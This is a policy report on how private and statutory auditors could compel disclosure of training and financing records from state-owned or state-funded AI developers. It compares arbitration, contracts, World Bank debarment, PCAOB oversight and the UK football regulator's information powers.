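# Audit access to the records of state-owned and state-funded AI developers

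## What is being audited, by whom, and what it means to compel disclosure

An audit of an AI developer is an outside examination of its records, systems and conduct that others can rely on when judging the developer's claims. It requires access to material the developer does not publish. Governments now own, direct or help fund several of the companies that train large AI models, which makes that access less certain. The question is whether an auditor without legal powers can obtain such a company's records and, if not, what powers it would need.

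In a hypothetical case, a private audit body (an auditor, evaluator, league or industry association whose authority comes from consent or contract rather than law) is checking a developer's claim that it trained one large model last year and no others. A sovereign wealth fund, a government-owned investment fund, holds most of the developer's shares. The auditor asks for the logs of the developer's computing clusters and for the agreements under which the fund pays for the clusters. The developer refuses, saying that the logs touch on national security and that the agreements are its shareholder's business. The auditor can then report the refusal or resign. Whether it can do more depends on what the developer has signed, where the developer does business, and which courts or officials have power over the developer.

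### Auditing and testing

Much of what people call AI auditing is testing, in which a tester sends questions to a model through its ordinary interface and scores the answers. Specialists call this black-box access because the tester sees neither the model's inner workings nor how the company made it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more broadly, to mean a systematic process in which a qualified party examines what an organisation does, records, builds and claims, to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. It uses "evaluation" for any measurement of a system or an organisation, and "verification" for confirming one specific claim, such as a figure for the computing power used in training.

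What an auditor can conclude depends on which of these it could do. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. The lowest takes a few weeks and, by their rough estimate, costs $300,000 to $600,000. An auditor at this level might report that it found no evidence, through the interface, that a model can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. It largely accepts the company's own statements and cannot detect an undisclosed training run. The second level adds months of direct evidence, but the auditor still cannot detect such a run. To say that no undisclosed run above an agreed size took place, an auditor needs at least the third level, with detailed logs, training data and authority to examine any system or decision. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might become feasible in early 2027 if serious investment began soon. Outside testing therefore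 cannot settle the claim in the invented case, because the auditor has no interface through which to query an undisclosed model.

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by object (a company's governance, its security, its models) and by step (designing the audit, collecting evidence, judging it). With state-backed developers, problems arise mainly in collecting evidence. The paper compares nine auditing regimes, mostly American, in fields such as aviation, nuclear security and company accounts. Public bodies were more involved where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive and failures could harm outsiders. The paper recommends that AI regulators guarantee access and consider statutory audits.

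The study did not measure how well any of the nine regimes works. It also assumes that private entities will build advanced AI, and it considers audits only within a single jurisdiction. Neither condition holds for a state-owned company that sells its services abroad. The comparison with aviation also obscures a conflict of interest. If the government that appoints the auditor also owns the developer, a public auditor is no longer obviously more independent than a private one.

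### Developers that a state owns, controls or funds

A state-owned developer is one in which a government, or a fund or company it controls, holds a controlling share. HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia is the clearest current example. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, holds 51 percent, and the oil company Saudi Aramco holds the other 49 percent through a wholly owned subsidiary, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026), which reported the shareholders' joint statement of 1 November. Aramco is contributing about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets. HUMAIN runs data centres and develops models, including the Arabic-language ALLaM. EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026) calls the two shareholders the country's "two heaviest state balance sheets", so HUMAIN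 has no private co-owner with its own reasons to want its records opened.

Governments can also direct a company without a published majority stake, through office-holders on its board or special voting rights. Such a developer is better called "state-controlled". G42, the Abu Dhabi group that serves as the United Arab Emirates' national AI champion, seems to be one, though the evidence, while fairly strong, is circumstantial. The country's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chairs it, and Microsoft has a $1.5 billion minority stake and a board seat, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, a secondhand account of Bloomberg's reporting. The article also lists two other shareholders, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Mubadala, a sovereign investor for the Government of Abu Dhabi, but doesn't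 give the size of their stakes.

It may also go out of date. Under a US Commerce Department rule of July 2026, G42's licence-free access to the most advanced AI chips ends in April 2027 unless the company wins renewed approval or becomes a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) cites export-control experts who said they had never seen such a condition. G42 has held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American buyers.

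A state-funded developer receives government money, computing power, contracts or minority investment without coming under government control. DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company behind a series of low-cost open models, is one example. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) estimates that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, still holds about 67.42 percent directly and indirectly. In November 2026 the company registered a new shareholder, a partnership through which 31 outside investors, including the telecom groups China Mobile and China Telecom, hold 17.265 percent. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that these investors have no votes.

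The size of a state's stake is a poor guide to its rights. China Mobile's investment company holds 7.6522 percent of the partnership, or about 1.3 percent of DeepSeek. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653 percent of the same partnership, so China Mobile's share probably cost about 8 billion. The national AI fund put in far less during the first round in June, about 980 million yuan out of some 51 billion. But it invested directly in the company and was the only outside investor to keep voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion* (2026). Only the investment agreement would show whether those voting rights came with a right to inspect the company's books.

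State funding in this sense is common. Beijing has launched dedicated national AI funds and committed hundreds of billions of yuan to AI ventures, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Private American laboratories also fall within the definition, at its outer edge. MGX is an Abu Dhabi investment company that Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs, and Mubadala is among its investors. *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, reports that MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round and took part in a $20 billion round at xAI. By May it had also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion round, according to WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026). These investments give a state-backed investor a set of documents about how the laboratories raised their capital, though they don't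 put Abu Dhabi in charge of the laboratories.

Here, "the owning state" means the government that owns, controls or funds the company under audit, even where "owning" overstates the tie.

### Training records and financing records

Training records document how a developer made a model. They cover the data, code, computing use, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), test results and incident logs. Financing records document who paid for the work and on what terms. They include share agreements, loans, grants, subsidised computing and customer contracts. Third parties often hold copies of both kinds of record, and these copies matter a good deal when the developer refuses access.

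| Record | Who else may hold a copy | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing logs | Cloud provider, data-centre operator, a shareholder that lends machines | How much computing each training run used |
| Data, code and checkpoints | Often nobody; sometimes a research partner | What the developer built, and from what |
| Test results and incident logs | Outside testers, affected customers | What the developer knew about a fault, and when |
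| Share and voting agreements | The owner, other investors | Who can direct the developer |
| Loans, grants and subsidised computing | Banks, ministries, state funds | Whether the resources it declares are complete |
| Customer contracts | The customers | Who else is paying, and for what |

An auditor wants both classes of record because each covers a gap in the other. Brundage and colleagues describe compute accounting, which systematically tracks computing power and compares the amount available with the uses that the developer declares. Its purpose is to confirm that the developer used the computing power as described and did not carry out a large run in secret. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer reports 100,000 AI chips. Over a year they supply 876 million chip-hours, and the developer's logs account for every one of them as training, service to customers or idle time. But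 suppose that its main shareholder has also lent it 20,000 chips in the shareholder's own building. Those chips supply another 175 million chip-hours, which the logs from the developer's own clusters do not record. The loan agreement is a financing record, and without it the auditor has no particular reason to ask about a second building. Confirming that nothing material is missing from what the auditor has seen is what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem. Financing records, in turn, can show that a developer had the chips, but not what it ran on them.

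As a developer's financing becomes more elaborate, more people hold parts of the record. HUMAIN's chief executive, Tareq Amin, told EnterpriseAM in October that the company plans to sign customers first and then use their contracts to attract debt and outside equity. A domestic infrastructure fund is seeking an initial $2.5 billion, and a separate fund would pay for the chips and other computing equipment. If the plan works, lenders, fund investors and customers will all have documents that an auditor might want, and some of them will be in countries where the Saudi government cannot tell them what to do with those documents.

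DeepSeek's first funding round shows how third parties' disclosures can reveal some information about a private AI developer. DeepSeek never announced the round, and as a private company it has no routine duty to disclose. Some pricing details became public in July 2026 because Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker, had put 40 million yuan into a fund that bought a stake. Korrun's stock-exchange filing stated that the fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265 percent, which implies a company value of about 351 billion yuan, according to the Reuters report in ARY News' *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* (2026). The filing did not specify whether the shares were new or what rights came with them, so an auditor could have learned the price from it but not who controls DeepSeek.

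Owners sometimes disclose as little as the companies they own. Mubadala, which has a portfolio of $385 billion, says in Zawya's *Strong performance by UAE portfolio drives Mubadala's growth in 2025* that it has not disclosed its annual revenue or net income since 2021 and instead publishes average returns over five and ten years. No one could use those averages to trace a payment to a particular AI developer.

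### Four routes to a record

The simplest way to get a developer's records is with its consent, which it can withdraw at any time. A contract obliges the developer to show the auditor certain records, either through a direct agreement or through membership of a body whose rules require it. Brundage and colleagues report that most deep access to AI companies today rests on one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that the developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the results. A contract binds only those who signed it, so if HUMAIN promised an auditor its financing records, the promise would not oblige the Public Investment Fund to produce its own copies.

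A statute can compel disclosure from people who never agreed to it. It gives an official, or an auditor the official appoints, the power to demand records or testimony, with penalties for refusal. A statute is of limited use against a company with no staff, assets or customers in the country that passed it. The last route is a court order, in which a judge directs a party to a dispute, or sometimes an outsider such as a bank, to produce documents. This requires an active case and a court with jurisdiction. When a foreign government or its agency holds the record, statutes and court orders are also limited by sovereign immunity, the rule that, with exceptions, one state's courts may not judge or coerce another state.

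Compelling disclosure, in the strict sense, means obtaining a record from a holder who would rather keep it. A duty to disclose does not necessarily include a means of enforcing it, and much of the confusion about audit rights comes from assuming that it does. A contract can oblige a developer to open its logs but provide no remedy if it refuses. Even a remedy may punish the refusal without producing the record, since a developer can pay a fine, or leave an association that was about to expel it, and still keep its logs.

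Auditors who cannot compel disclosure have a weaker tool, the adverse inference. A tribunal may conclude that a withheld document would have hurt the party that withheld it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do the same when a company refuses access without adequate justification, and they cite two financial auditing standards as precedent. The precedent is loose, because under those standards an accountant who cannot get the evidence normally qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. Readers can then conclude that the accounts remain unproven, but not that the missing papers were damaging. A missing opinion is serious for a listed company because investors and exchanges expect one, but it may not matter to a developer whose capital comes from a sovereign wealth fund.

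There are three views on which route to disclosure can work. The first is that agreement is enough, because developers want customers, investors and access to markets badly enough to open their records in exchange. The second is that only statutory power can work, because a developer with something to hide will break or abandon any agreement that would expose it. The third is that only the owning state can open the records, because no private contract or foreign law can force a government to reveal what it has decided to keep secret.

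## The view that agreement is enough

Companies often show outsiders confidential material when no law requires it. A firm that wants a buyer opens its files to potential acquirers, and a firm worried about hackers pays testers to break into its network. Brundage and colleagues cite both practices as evidence that AI developers could open their records on similar terms.

Supporters of this view hold that a private audit body doesn't need a special legal power to demand records if the developer has signed a contract that ordinary courts will enforce and also wants something the body can take away. They needn't believe that developers are honest or that law is irrelevant.

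### From a signature to a court order

Suppose that the developer in the earlier hypothetical, whose main shareholder is a sovereign wealth fund, joins an industry association. The association's rules are a contract, so by joining, the developer promises to keep certain records, cooperate with inquiries and take disputes to arbitration, in which privately appointed judges make a binding decision. Sports leagues work similarly, and the Premier League's dispute with Manchester City is partly about a duty to cooperate. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues want the agreement to specify what the auditor may examine, how it may store and use the information, and when access may widen or end. They would send disputes quickly to an independent mediator so that a developer cannot stall an audit by arguing about its scope.

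Arbitration can give the association something close to a subpoena without any law about AI. If the developer refuses to produce a record, the association can start an arbitration and ask the tribunal to order production. If the arbitration has its seat, or legal home, in England, the tribunal can turn an order that the developer has ignored into a peremptory order, a final demand. Arbitration Law Monthly's *Peremptory orders* explains that a court can then order the developer to comply under section 42 of the *Arbitration Act 1996*, and that a developer that still refuses risks punishment for contempt of court.

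The parties can agree to exclude the court's help. Unless they have agreed in advance that the power is available, the tribunal must apply to the court itself or give the association permission to apply. The applicant must also have exhausted any remedy within the arbitration, and the court may still decline. Arbitration Law Monthly counted only a handful of applications in almost twenty years. This might mean that most firms obey tribunals, or that claimants find other kinds of pressure quicker. The latest case in that count, from 2015, was between Pearl Petroleum and others and the Kurdistan Regional Government of Iraq, so the procedure has come up at least once in a dispute with a public body.

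Section 42 of the *Arbitration Act 1996* applies only to parties to the arbitration. A tribunal has no power over anyone else, even when an outsider's documents may decide the dispute, according to the law firm Clyde & Co's *Spotlight on Non-party Document Production Orders for Arbitration from England and Wales* (2026). Two other sections partly fill the gap. Under section 43, a party can ask the court to summon a witness to testify or bring documents, if the tribunal permits it or the other side agrees. The witness must be in the United Kingdom and the proceedings must take place in England, Wales or Northern Ireland, although the formal seat can be abroad. Section 44 lets the court make orders on matters such as preserving evidence and inspecting property. Since August 2025 it has expressly allowed these orders against "any other person" as well as a party, which settled an earlier uncertainty,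 according to the law firm Reed Smith.

Seven weeks after that amendment took effect, the High Court's *VXJ v FY & Ors* (2025) showed how little an outsider may have to hand over. In the anonymised judgment, a mining company had brought a London arbitration against a party, evidently a government, that had imposed several hundred million dollars in taxes and penalties on it. The government counterclaimed, alleging corruption and mismanagement, and sought supporting documents from two English companies higher up the mining company's ownership chain, one of which indirectly held 66 percent of its shares. Neither company had signed the investment agreement. An AI audit might reverse these roles, with a private body seeking a government's papers, but it would meet the same obstacle.

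The tribunal could not give the owners orders, so it told the mining company to make "best efforts" to get the documents from them. It noted that a subsidiary generally cannot instruct its parent company. The owners declined, claiming legal privilege over an investigation into the corruption allegations and saying that only their own senior decision-makers, not the mining company, had access to certain technical reports. The government applied to the court under sections 43 and 44 and lost on both.

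Mr Justice Calver based his decision on the difference between a witness summons and disclosure. In disclosure, a party searches its files for everything that falls within a category. A summons must identify particular documents that probably exist and that the witness probably holds. The applicant must also show that the tribunal needs them to decide the case fairly, not just that they might be useful. One of the government's requests would have required the owners to search a 2.5-terabyte tape archive. Their solicitor estimated that the review would take months and cost hundreds of thousands of pounds. A request for all reports about the mine since 2016 also failed, because someone would have had to search for them and judge which ones counted. The judge thought section 44 didn't help the government because it concerns a document as a physical object. A court might use it to let an expert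 examine a disputed signature, but not to give a party the information in the document.

An association might therefore obtain one identified loan agreement from a bank in London, if the tribunal needed it, but it could not obtain "all agreements under which the fund supplied computing power". An auditor looking for machines that nobody has mentioned needs to make the broader request.

### Drawing conclusions without the document

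The government in *VXJ* could still ask the tribunal to draw an adverse inference. The tribunal had warned that if the owners supplied evidence that helped the mining company and withheld the rest, it would take that into account. The judge left the matter to the tribunal. An adverse inference relies on the reasoning that a party would normally produce a document that helped its case. This reasoning is most persuasive when the document probably exists and the party could easily get it and has no innocent reason to withhold it.

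State ownership weakens the inference from a refusal, because a developer may be unable to obtain its owner's papers and the owner may keep everything secret by policy. To take invented numbers, suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer has hidden a training run. If private developers refuse access 90 percent of the time when they have hidden a run and 10 percent of the time when they haven't, a refusal raises the auditor's estimate to about 69 percent. If a secretive state owner refuses 95 percent of the time when there is a hidden run and 80 percent of the time when there isn't, a refusal raises the estimate only to about 23 percent. Even a justified inference lacks detail. It might support the conclusion that the shareholder lent the developer extra machines, but not a figure for how many.

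Accountants use a more cautious method. *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)*, as published by South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, covers what an auditor does when management restricts access, which accountants call a scope limitation. The auditor first asks management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor tells the client's board and looks for other evidence that would serve the same purpose. If the auditor finds enough, the restriction doesn't affect the audit opinion.

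If there isn't, the auditor considers how far undetected errors might extend. If they could be material but not pervasive, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the gap. If they could be both material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws where that is lawful and practicable, and otherwise disclaims an opinion, which means declining to give one. The auditor has to explain why it could not get the evidence, and if it disclaims an opinion on the accounts, it can't approve part of them. An adverse opinion, which declares the accounts wrong, requires evidence that they are wrong.

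An AI auditor could apply the same rules. If the developer opens its computing logs but withholds its agreements with the sovereign fund, the auditor could probably still confirm a claim that one released model had passed certain tests. But the auditor should disclaim an opinion on a claim that no other large training run took place, because the agreements might reveal a second set of machines. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list what the auditor did not examine and why, including any denial of access. The auditor can publish this without the developer's cooperation, so long as their contract doesn't let the developer block publication.

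### Debarment instead of a subpoena

The World Bank uses contracts to obtain records from companies in many countries, and it seriously penalizes companies that refuse. Its Integrity Vice Presidency has investigated suspected misconduct on Bank-financed projects since 1999. The unit relies on inspection rights in the Bank's contracts and procurement guidelines, according to the National Law Review. The World Bank's *Bank Procedure Sanctions Proceedings and Settlements in Bank Financed Projects* (2023) lists obstruction alongside corruption, fraud, coercion and collusion as grounds for a sanctions case. Obstruction includes hindering the Bank's contractual audit rights, and past cases have involved refusals to cooperate, incomplete or fabricated documents, and deleted emails, according to LexBlog.

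The main threat is debarment, which shuts a company out of work financed by the World Bank. Under a 2010 agreement, the African, Asian and Inter-American development banks and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development generally also debar the same company. A company that refuses one inspection can therefore lose access to contracts financed by five institutions.

These rights can extend to companies that never won a contract. The World Bank (2017) describes a company that lost a bid in June 2013. That November, investigators asked to inspect accounts and records of the company and its affiliates. Over the next six months, the two sides exchanged letters, held a conference call and met at the company's offices in Bangladesh. The investigators eventually accused the company of deliberately refusing an audit of its books and records relating to the bid.

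The Bank can debar a contractor that refuses to open its books, but it may still not get to see them. The threat of debarment is persuasive because many contractors want projects financed by development banks. A state-owned builder that needs such work faces the same choice as a private one, but its government may be able to give it enough work at home to make debarment tolerable.

### What an AI developer would agree to open

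Brundage and colleagues apply a similar idea to frontier AI developers, whose models are among the most advanced. The table lists the main types of access a company would have to allow at each of their four levels of assurance. Each level requires all the access from the level below, plus more.

| Level | Main access | What could still escape the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | An interface to several versions of the model, the ability to switch safety filters off, an organisation chart, written statements about training | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
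| 2: moderate | Samples of training and testing logs, records of how the company allocated computing power, some training data, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | The inner workings of all models, training data, full computing accounts, safety-related internal communications, authority to examine any system or decision | Compromised monitoring systems; collusion among several parties; tampered hardware supplies |
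| 4: very high | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Evasion methods that the designers of the checks had not foreseen |

Audits cost more as access increases. Brundage and colleagues very tentatively estimate $1 million or more for an audit at the second level and several million dollars a year at the third or fourth. At the third level, they also want someone other than the developer to pay the auditor.

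They expect developers to agree because an audit can help them sell their models. Businesses and government agencies that lack the expertise to test a model themselves could rely on the auditor's work. Insurers could offer better terms to customers who choose audited models, and a company facing a lawsuit could use an audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. Audits would also help a careful developer distinguish itself from a rival that makes the same safety claims but spends less on safety. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, a product-testing organisation, as evidence that companies will pay for certification when buyers avoid uncertified goods.

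Developers have sometimes agreed to open non-public material to outside reviewers. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at level one, the lowest level and the only one developers have agreed to so far.

Brundage and colleagues don't think that market incentives are sufficient. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, don't prioritise selling to businesses or even releasing a product, and others may gain from cutting corners. They recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for sensitive uses, and that a supervisory body have the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also discuss a general legal requirement in case market pressure is too weak. At the fourth level, they expect government involvement to be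 necessary for legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. This is a considerable concession in the case of state-owned developers, which can readily cite national security when they refuse access. The paper makes a good case for having private auditors do most of the auditing, but a weaker case for relying on contracts alone.

### Whether the developer needs what the body can withhold

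The view depends on this premise, which can be written as an inequality. Let B be the value to the developer of whatever the audit body can withhold, p the chance that the body will withhold it if the developer refuses access, and C the developer's loss from opening its records. Leaving fines aside, a developer that cares only about these losses opens its records when pB is greater than C.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an association's certificate brings a developer $500 million in profit from customers who insist on it, and that a developer that refuses access to its records has a 50 percent chance of being expelled. The expected loss from refusing is $250 million. If a state owner would replace $400 million of the lost profit, the expected loss falls to $50 million, and the developer will refuse access to any records whose disclosure would cost it more than that. State ownership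 may also raise C, because the records could expose the government's business as well as the developer's.

Developers differ in how much they need outsiders. HUMAIN wants outside customers and lenders, who could make an audit a condition of doing business. DeepSeek seems less exposed to this pressure, because investors who accepted non-voting shares may have had little leverage to demand an audit.

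Developers also have to be persuaded to sign in the first place, and one with something serious to hide has the strongest reason to stay out. Supporters can answer that customers will grow suspicious of a developer that refuses to join once most of its competitors have. That seems plausible, but it won't help much while few developers belong. Brundage and colleagues themselves worry that selective participation would burden the responsible developers.

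### Records held by those who never signed

Even a cooperative developer can hand over only the records it holds or has a right to obtain. In the earlier example, a shareholder lent 20,000 chips that it housed in its own building, so the shareholder may have the only complete logs. The developer might then be unable to produce them, even if it had signed the strictest audit clause.

The association could ask the developer to promise that its owner will cooperate. If the owner then refused, the developer would be in breach and the association could fine or expel it. This would put pressure on the owner, but only through the developer. The World Bank's request for affiliates' records has a similar limit when the company receiving it doesn't control the affiliate.

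A better solution is for the owner to sign as well. The sovereign fund would then owe the association its own records, and as controlling shareholder it could usually direct the developer to produce the rest. It would also be a party to any arbitration, so the association could seek an order against it under section 42, subject to any immunity it could claim as an arm of a state. Without the fund's signature, the association would have to rely on a witness summons under section 43. The application in *VXJ* failed even though the owners were English companies, and section 43 would not apply to a fund with no presence in the United Kingdom.

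The association can make the fund's signature a condition of membership. But a fund that wants to keep its agreements private can refuse to sign, and the developer it controls can do without the membership.

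## The view that only statutory power is enough

Supporters of this view want auditors to have statutory power because a sovereign fund that refuses to sign an audit agreement has no obligation to the auditor. They expect such refusals whenever the records matter. They can accept that contracts work for routine audits of willing developers, but they are concerned about developers that have something to hide, or whose owners do.

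### Where a contract fails

Unlike a contract, a statute can bind a developer's owner, banks and customers without their agreement, at least within the country that passed it.

Contracts also do little to deter lies. Suppose a developer's finance director tells a private auditor in writing that the main shareholder has lent the company no chips. If the auditor finds out that this is false, an association can expel the developer or claim damages, but a rich state owner can make up the loss. A criminal penalty falls on the finance director, and the shareholder can't serve a prison sentence in the director's place, so the director has a personal reason not to sign even if the company insists. Fraud law already covers some lies to private auditors, but in England a prosecutor must generally prove dishonesty and an intention to make a gain or cause a loss. An audit law can cover people who don't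 care whether their answers are true.

An audited developer can also renegotiate its audit terms. It can let a contract lapse after an awkward audit and hire someone else. Members of an association can vote to narrow its rules, whereas they can lobby legislators but not vote on the law. Legal 500's *What A State* (2026), a law firm's account of the first report by England's new football regulator, describes a similar weakness in leagues controlled by their own clubs. Spending rules that the clubs in the top two divisions agreed among themselves have made their losses worse.

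### A private corporation with public powers

Statutory power need not belong to a government department. The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act made the PCAOB a nonprofit corporation, not a government agency, and gave it the power to register accounting firms, set auditing standards, and inspect and discipline firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, oversees it (SEC, 2026).

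An accounting firm must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) before it may audit a company with securities on the American public markets. To register, the firm must consent to provide documents and testimony when the PCAOB asks, and it must make the same consent a condition of employment for its audit staff. Registering resembles joining an association with audit rules, except that a firm that doesn't register cannot lawfully audit these companies.

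The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller firms at least once every three years. In an investigation it can demand documents and testimony from a registered firm and its staff. If they refuse, it can suspend them, bar them or revoke the firm's registration. It can ask a client or a bank for documents, but to compel their production it has to ask the SEC to issue a subpoena, which a federal court can enforce.

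An AI body on this model would supervise auditors more than developers. It could see whatever a developer had shown its auditor, but not a loan agreement that the developer had hidden from the auditor. To get that agreement from the lender, the body would need something like the SEC's subpoena power.

Section 106 of Sarbanes-Oxley holds foreign firms that audit companies on the American markets to the same rules as American firms. A foreign firm that does only part of an audit may still have to produce its working papers (its record of the audit evidence) on request, and American courts can enforce the request. Since 2010, a registered firm that relies on a foreign firm's work must also get the foreign firm's agreement to produce those papers. An AI law could copy this by requiring a developer to get a foreign cloud provider's consent to an audit before training a model on the provider's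 machines. But Section 106 doesn't make foreign governments cooperate, and for years China kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting firms there.

The PCAOB's mixed status led to a constitutional challenge by Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm, and an advocacy group. The PCAOB had inspected the firm, criticised its audits and opened an investigation. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Congress had given board members too much protection from removal by the President. The SEC could remove them only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the President could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Court struck down the board members' protection, so the SEC could remove them at will, but left the PCAOB's powers in place.

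The Court did not rule on how much coercive power a truly private corporation could hold, because both sides agreed that the PCAOB was part of the government for constitutional purposes, whatever Congress had called it. Still, an American AI association with power to compel records would probably face the same demand for government control.

The SEC has used its control heavily in 2026. According to a second SEC release (2026), it approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4 percent less than the year before, and cut pay by 52 percent for the chair and 42 percent for other members. In March it advertised jobs in a new enforcement group for auditing violations. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may be taking over as the main enforcer against auditors, though the SEC hasn't said so. One possible reason is that the PCAOB must keep its investigations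 confidential until a settlement or final decision. The SEC's chief accountant said accounting firms try to "slow roll" PCAOB cases, which can delay disclosure for years.

### English football's new regulator

English football has moved from private rules towards law more recently. According to Sports Litigation Alert's *UK's Independent Football Regulator receives Royal Assent and Passes into Law*, the collapse of clubs such as Bury, the financial damage from Covid-19 and an attempt to form a breakaway European Super League in April 2021 prompted a government review. The resulting *Football Governance Act 2025* created the Independent Football Regulator. The law has only partly replaced the leagues' own rules, but all 116 clubs in the top five men's divisions will need a public licence to compete from the 2027/28 season.

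Section 65 of the *Football Governance Act 2025* lets the regulator demand information from any "person" if it considers the information necessary for its work. It can ask for a whole category of documents, which the High Court did not allow under a witness summons in *VXJ*. It can also require people to obtain information they don't have, to keep records they would not otherwise keep, and to explain where missing information is. It does not need an open investigation, as Morgan Lewis' *Football Governance Act* (2026) points out. An AI regulator with similar powers could therefore ask for "all agreements under which the fund supplied computing power" without knowing whether any existed. Legal privilege would still protect some documents, as it does under the football law.

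Once the regulator opens an investigation, it can require anyone to answer questions. With a warrant from the High Court or the Competition Appeal Tribunal, its officers can search business premises and demand passwords and encryption keys. The warrant covers information on the premises and information "accessible from" them. In an AI case, similar wording might cover logs on a foreign server that staff could open from a London office.

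The regulator can also appoint an outside expert to report on a club. The expert must have the right skills and no conflict of interest. They can demand information from any person, with penalties for refusal. This would suit AI audits well, because a private specialist could do the technical work and obtain information without the developer's consent.

The *Football Governance Act 2025* sets different maximum fines for people who fail to provide information without a reasonable excuse:

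| Who fails to provide it | Highest fixed fine | Highest daily fine |
|---|---|---|
| A club or its owner | 10% of the club's revenue | 10% of the club's daily revenue |
| A club officer who isn't an owner | 10% of the officer's pay or £75,000, whichever is higher | 10% of the officer's daily pay or £25,000, whichever is higher |
| Anyone else, such as a bank or sponsor | £75,000 | £25,000 |

The regulator can combine a fixed fine with a daily one. A hypothetical club with revenue of £500 million could face a fixed fine of £50 million plus about £137,000 a day.

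The definition of "owner" is hard to apply to state funds. An owner must be an individual or a registered society, which is a type of cooperative or community organisation. A sovereign fund set up as a company is neither, so the regulator would have to treat the person who controls the fund as the owner. The fund itself would seem to fall into the table's last row. Fines of £25,000 a day come to about £9.1 million a year, which a large sovereign fund could easily pay. The club could face a larger fine if it belongs to a corporate group, because the cap then depends on the whole group's revenue, which could include the fund's revenue if the fund is the parent company.

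Under the *Football Governance Act 2025*, refusing to give the regulator information leads to public censure and fines, but knowingly or recklessly giving it materially false information can lead to up to two years in prison. The same applies to someone who lies to another person knowing that the lie will reach the regulator, so a fund's executive could commit an offence by misleading the club. Destroying or concealing information that the regulator has required is also a crime.

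Dechert's *The UK Football Governance Act 2025* lists suspension of a club's licence as another possible result of refusing documents, but the regulator must first find a breach from a separate list, such as breaking a licence condition or obstructing an appointed expert, and then an aggravating factor. One such factor is that the club has intentionally and persistently refused to cooperate with the investigation and lesser sanctions won't end the breach. A suspension can't begin before the season ends.

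The regulator may pass information to the leagues for purposes connected with its own work, but the leagues generally can't use it for anything else. A private AI association that wanted to use a regulator's evidence to enforce its own rules would need a law with broader wording.

The football regulator's power to demand information has applied in full since 1 November 2025, and according to Clarke Willmott, its investigation and enforcement powers date from 12 December. Since 5 May 2026, nobody may become an owner until the regulator has found them suitable (Lewis Silkin, *The Football Governance Act 2025*, 2026), which gives the regulator some leverage over a fund's representatives before a purchase. Clubs could apply for provisional licences from 2 November (Fox Williams, *IFR Licensing*, 2026). Nine days later, the regulator proposed that clubs below the Premier League hold at least a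 month's wages in reserve (Gallagher, *Football regulator proposes reserves of more than £10m for some clubs*, 2026).

The UK football regulator's early work suggests that many clubs will answer questions about their finances. Two-thirds reported that they couldn't survive more than 90 days without new money from their owners. At least one club declined to help the regulator's consultants, Boston Consulting Group, because of concern about the cost of their contract, according to an unnamed source in The Straits Times' *UK football regulator to cost clubs £20m a year, double earlier forecasts* (2026). These responses are weak evidence of how clubs will respond to a formal demand. The regulator apparently hasn't yet had to pursue a foreign state owner that refused one.

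### When should a public body do the audit?

Stein and colleagues have a three-step test for deciding when public bodies should audit AI themselves. The first step measures how critical an audit is, based on the sensitivity of the information, the cost of checking it, uncertainty about the risks, and the possible harm to outsiders. When these are high, a public body or an auditor it appoints should do more of the work. In American aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits and in collecting and judging evidence. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies assess the auditors.

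The second step is to consider efficiency, which matters more when an audit is less critical. The audit can then go to whoever has, or can build, the necessary staff, expertise and access. The third step is to assign auditors to each part of the process. For advanced AI, Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in safety-critical tests that require full or partial access to a model's inner workings. Private firms could audit company governance and security, and run tests through the ordinary interface, all under public supervision.

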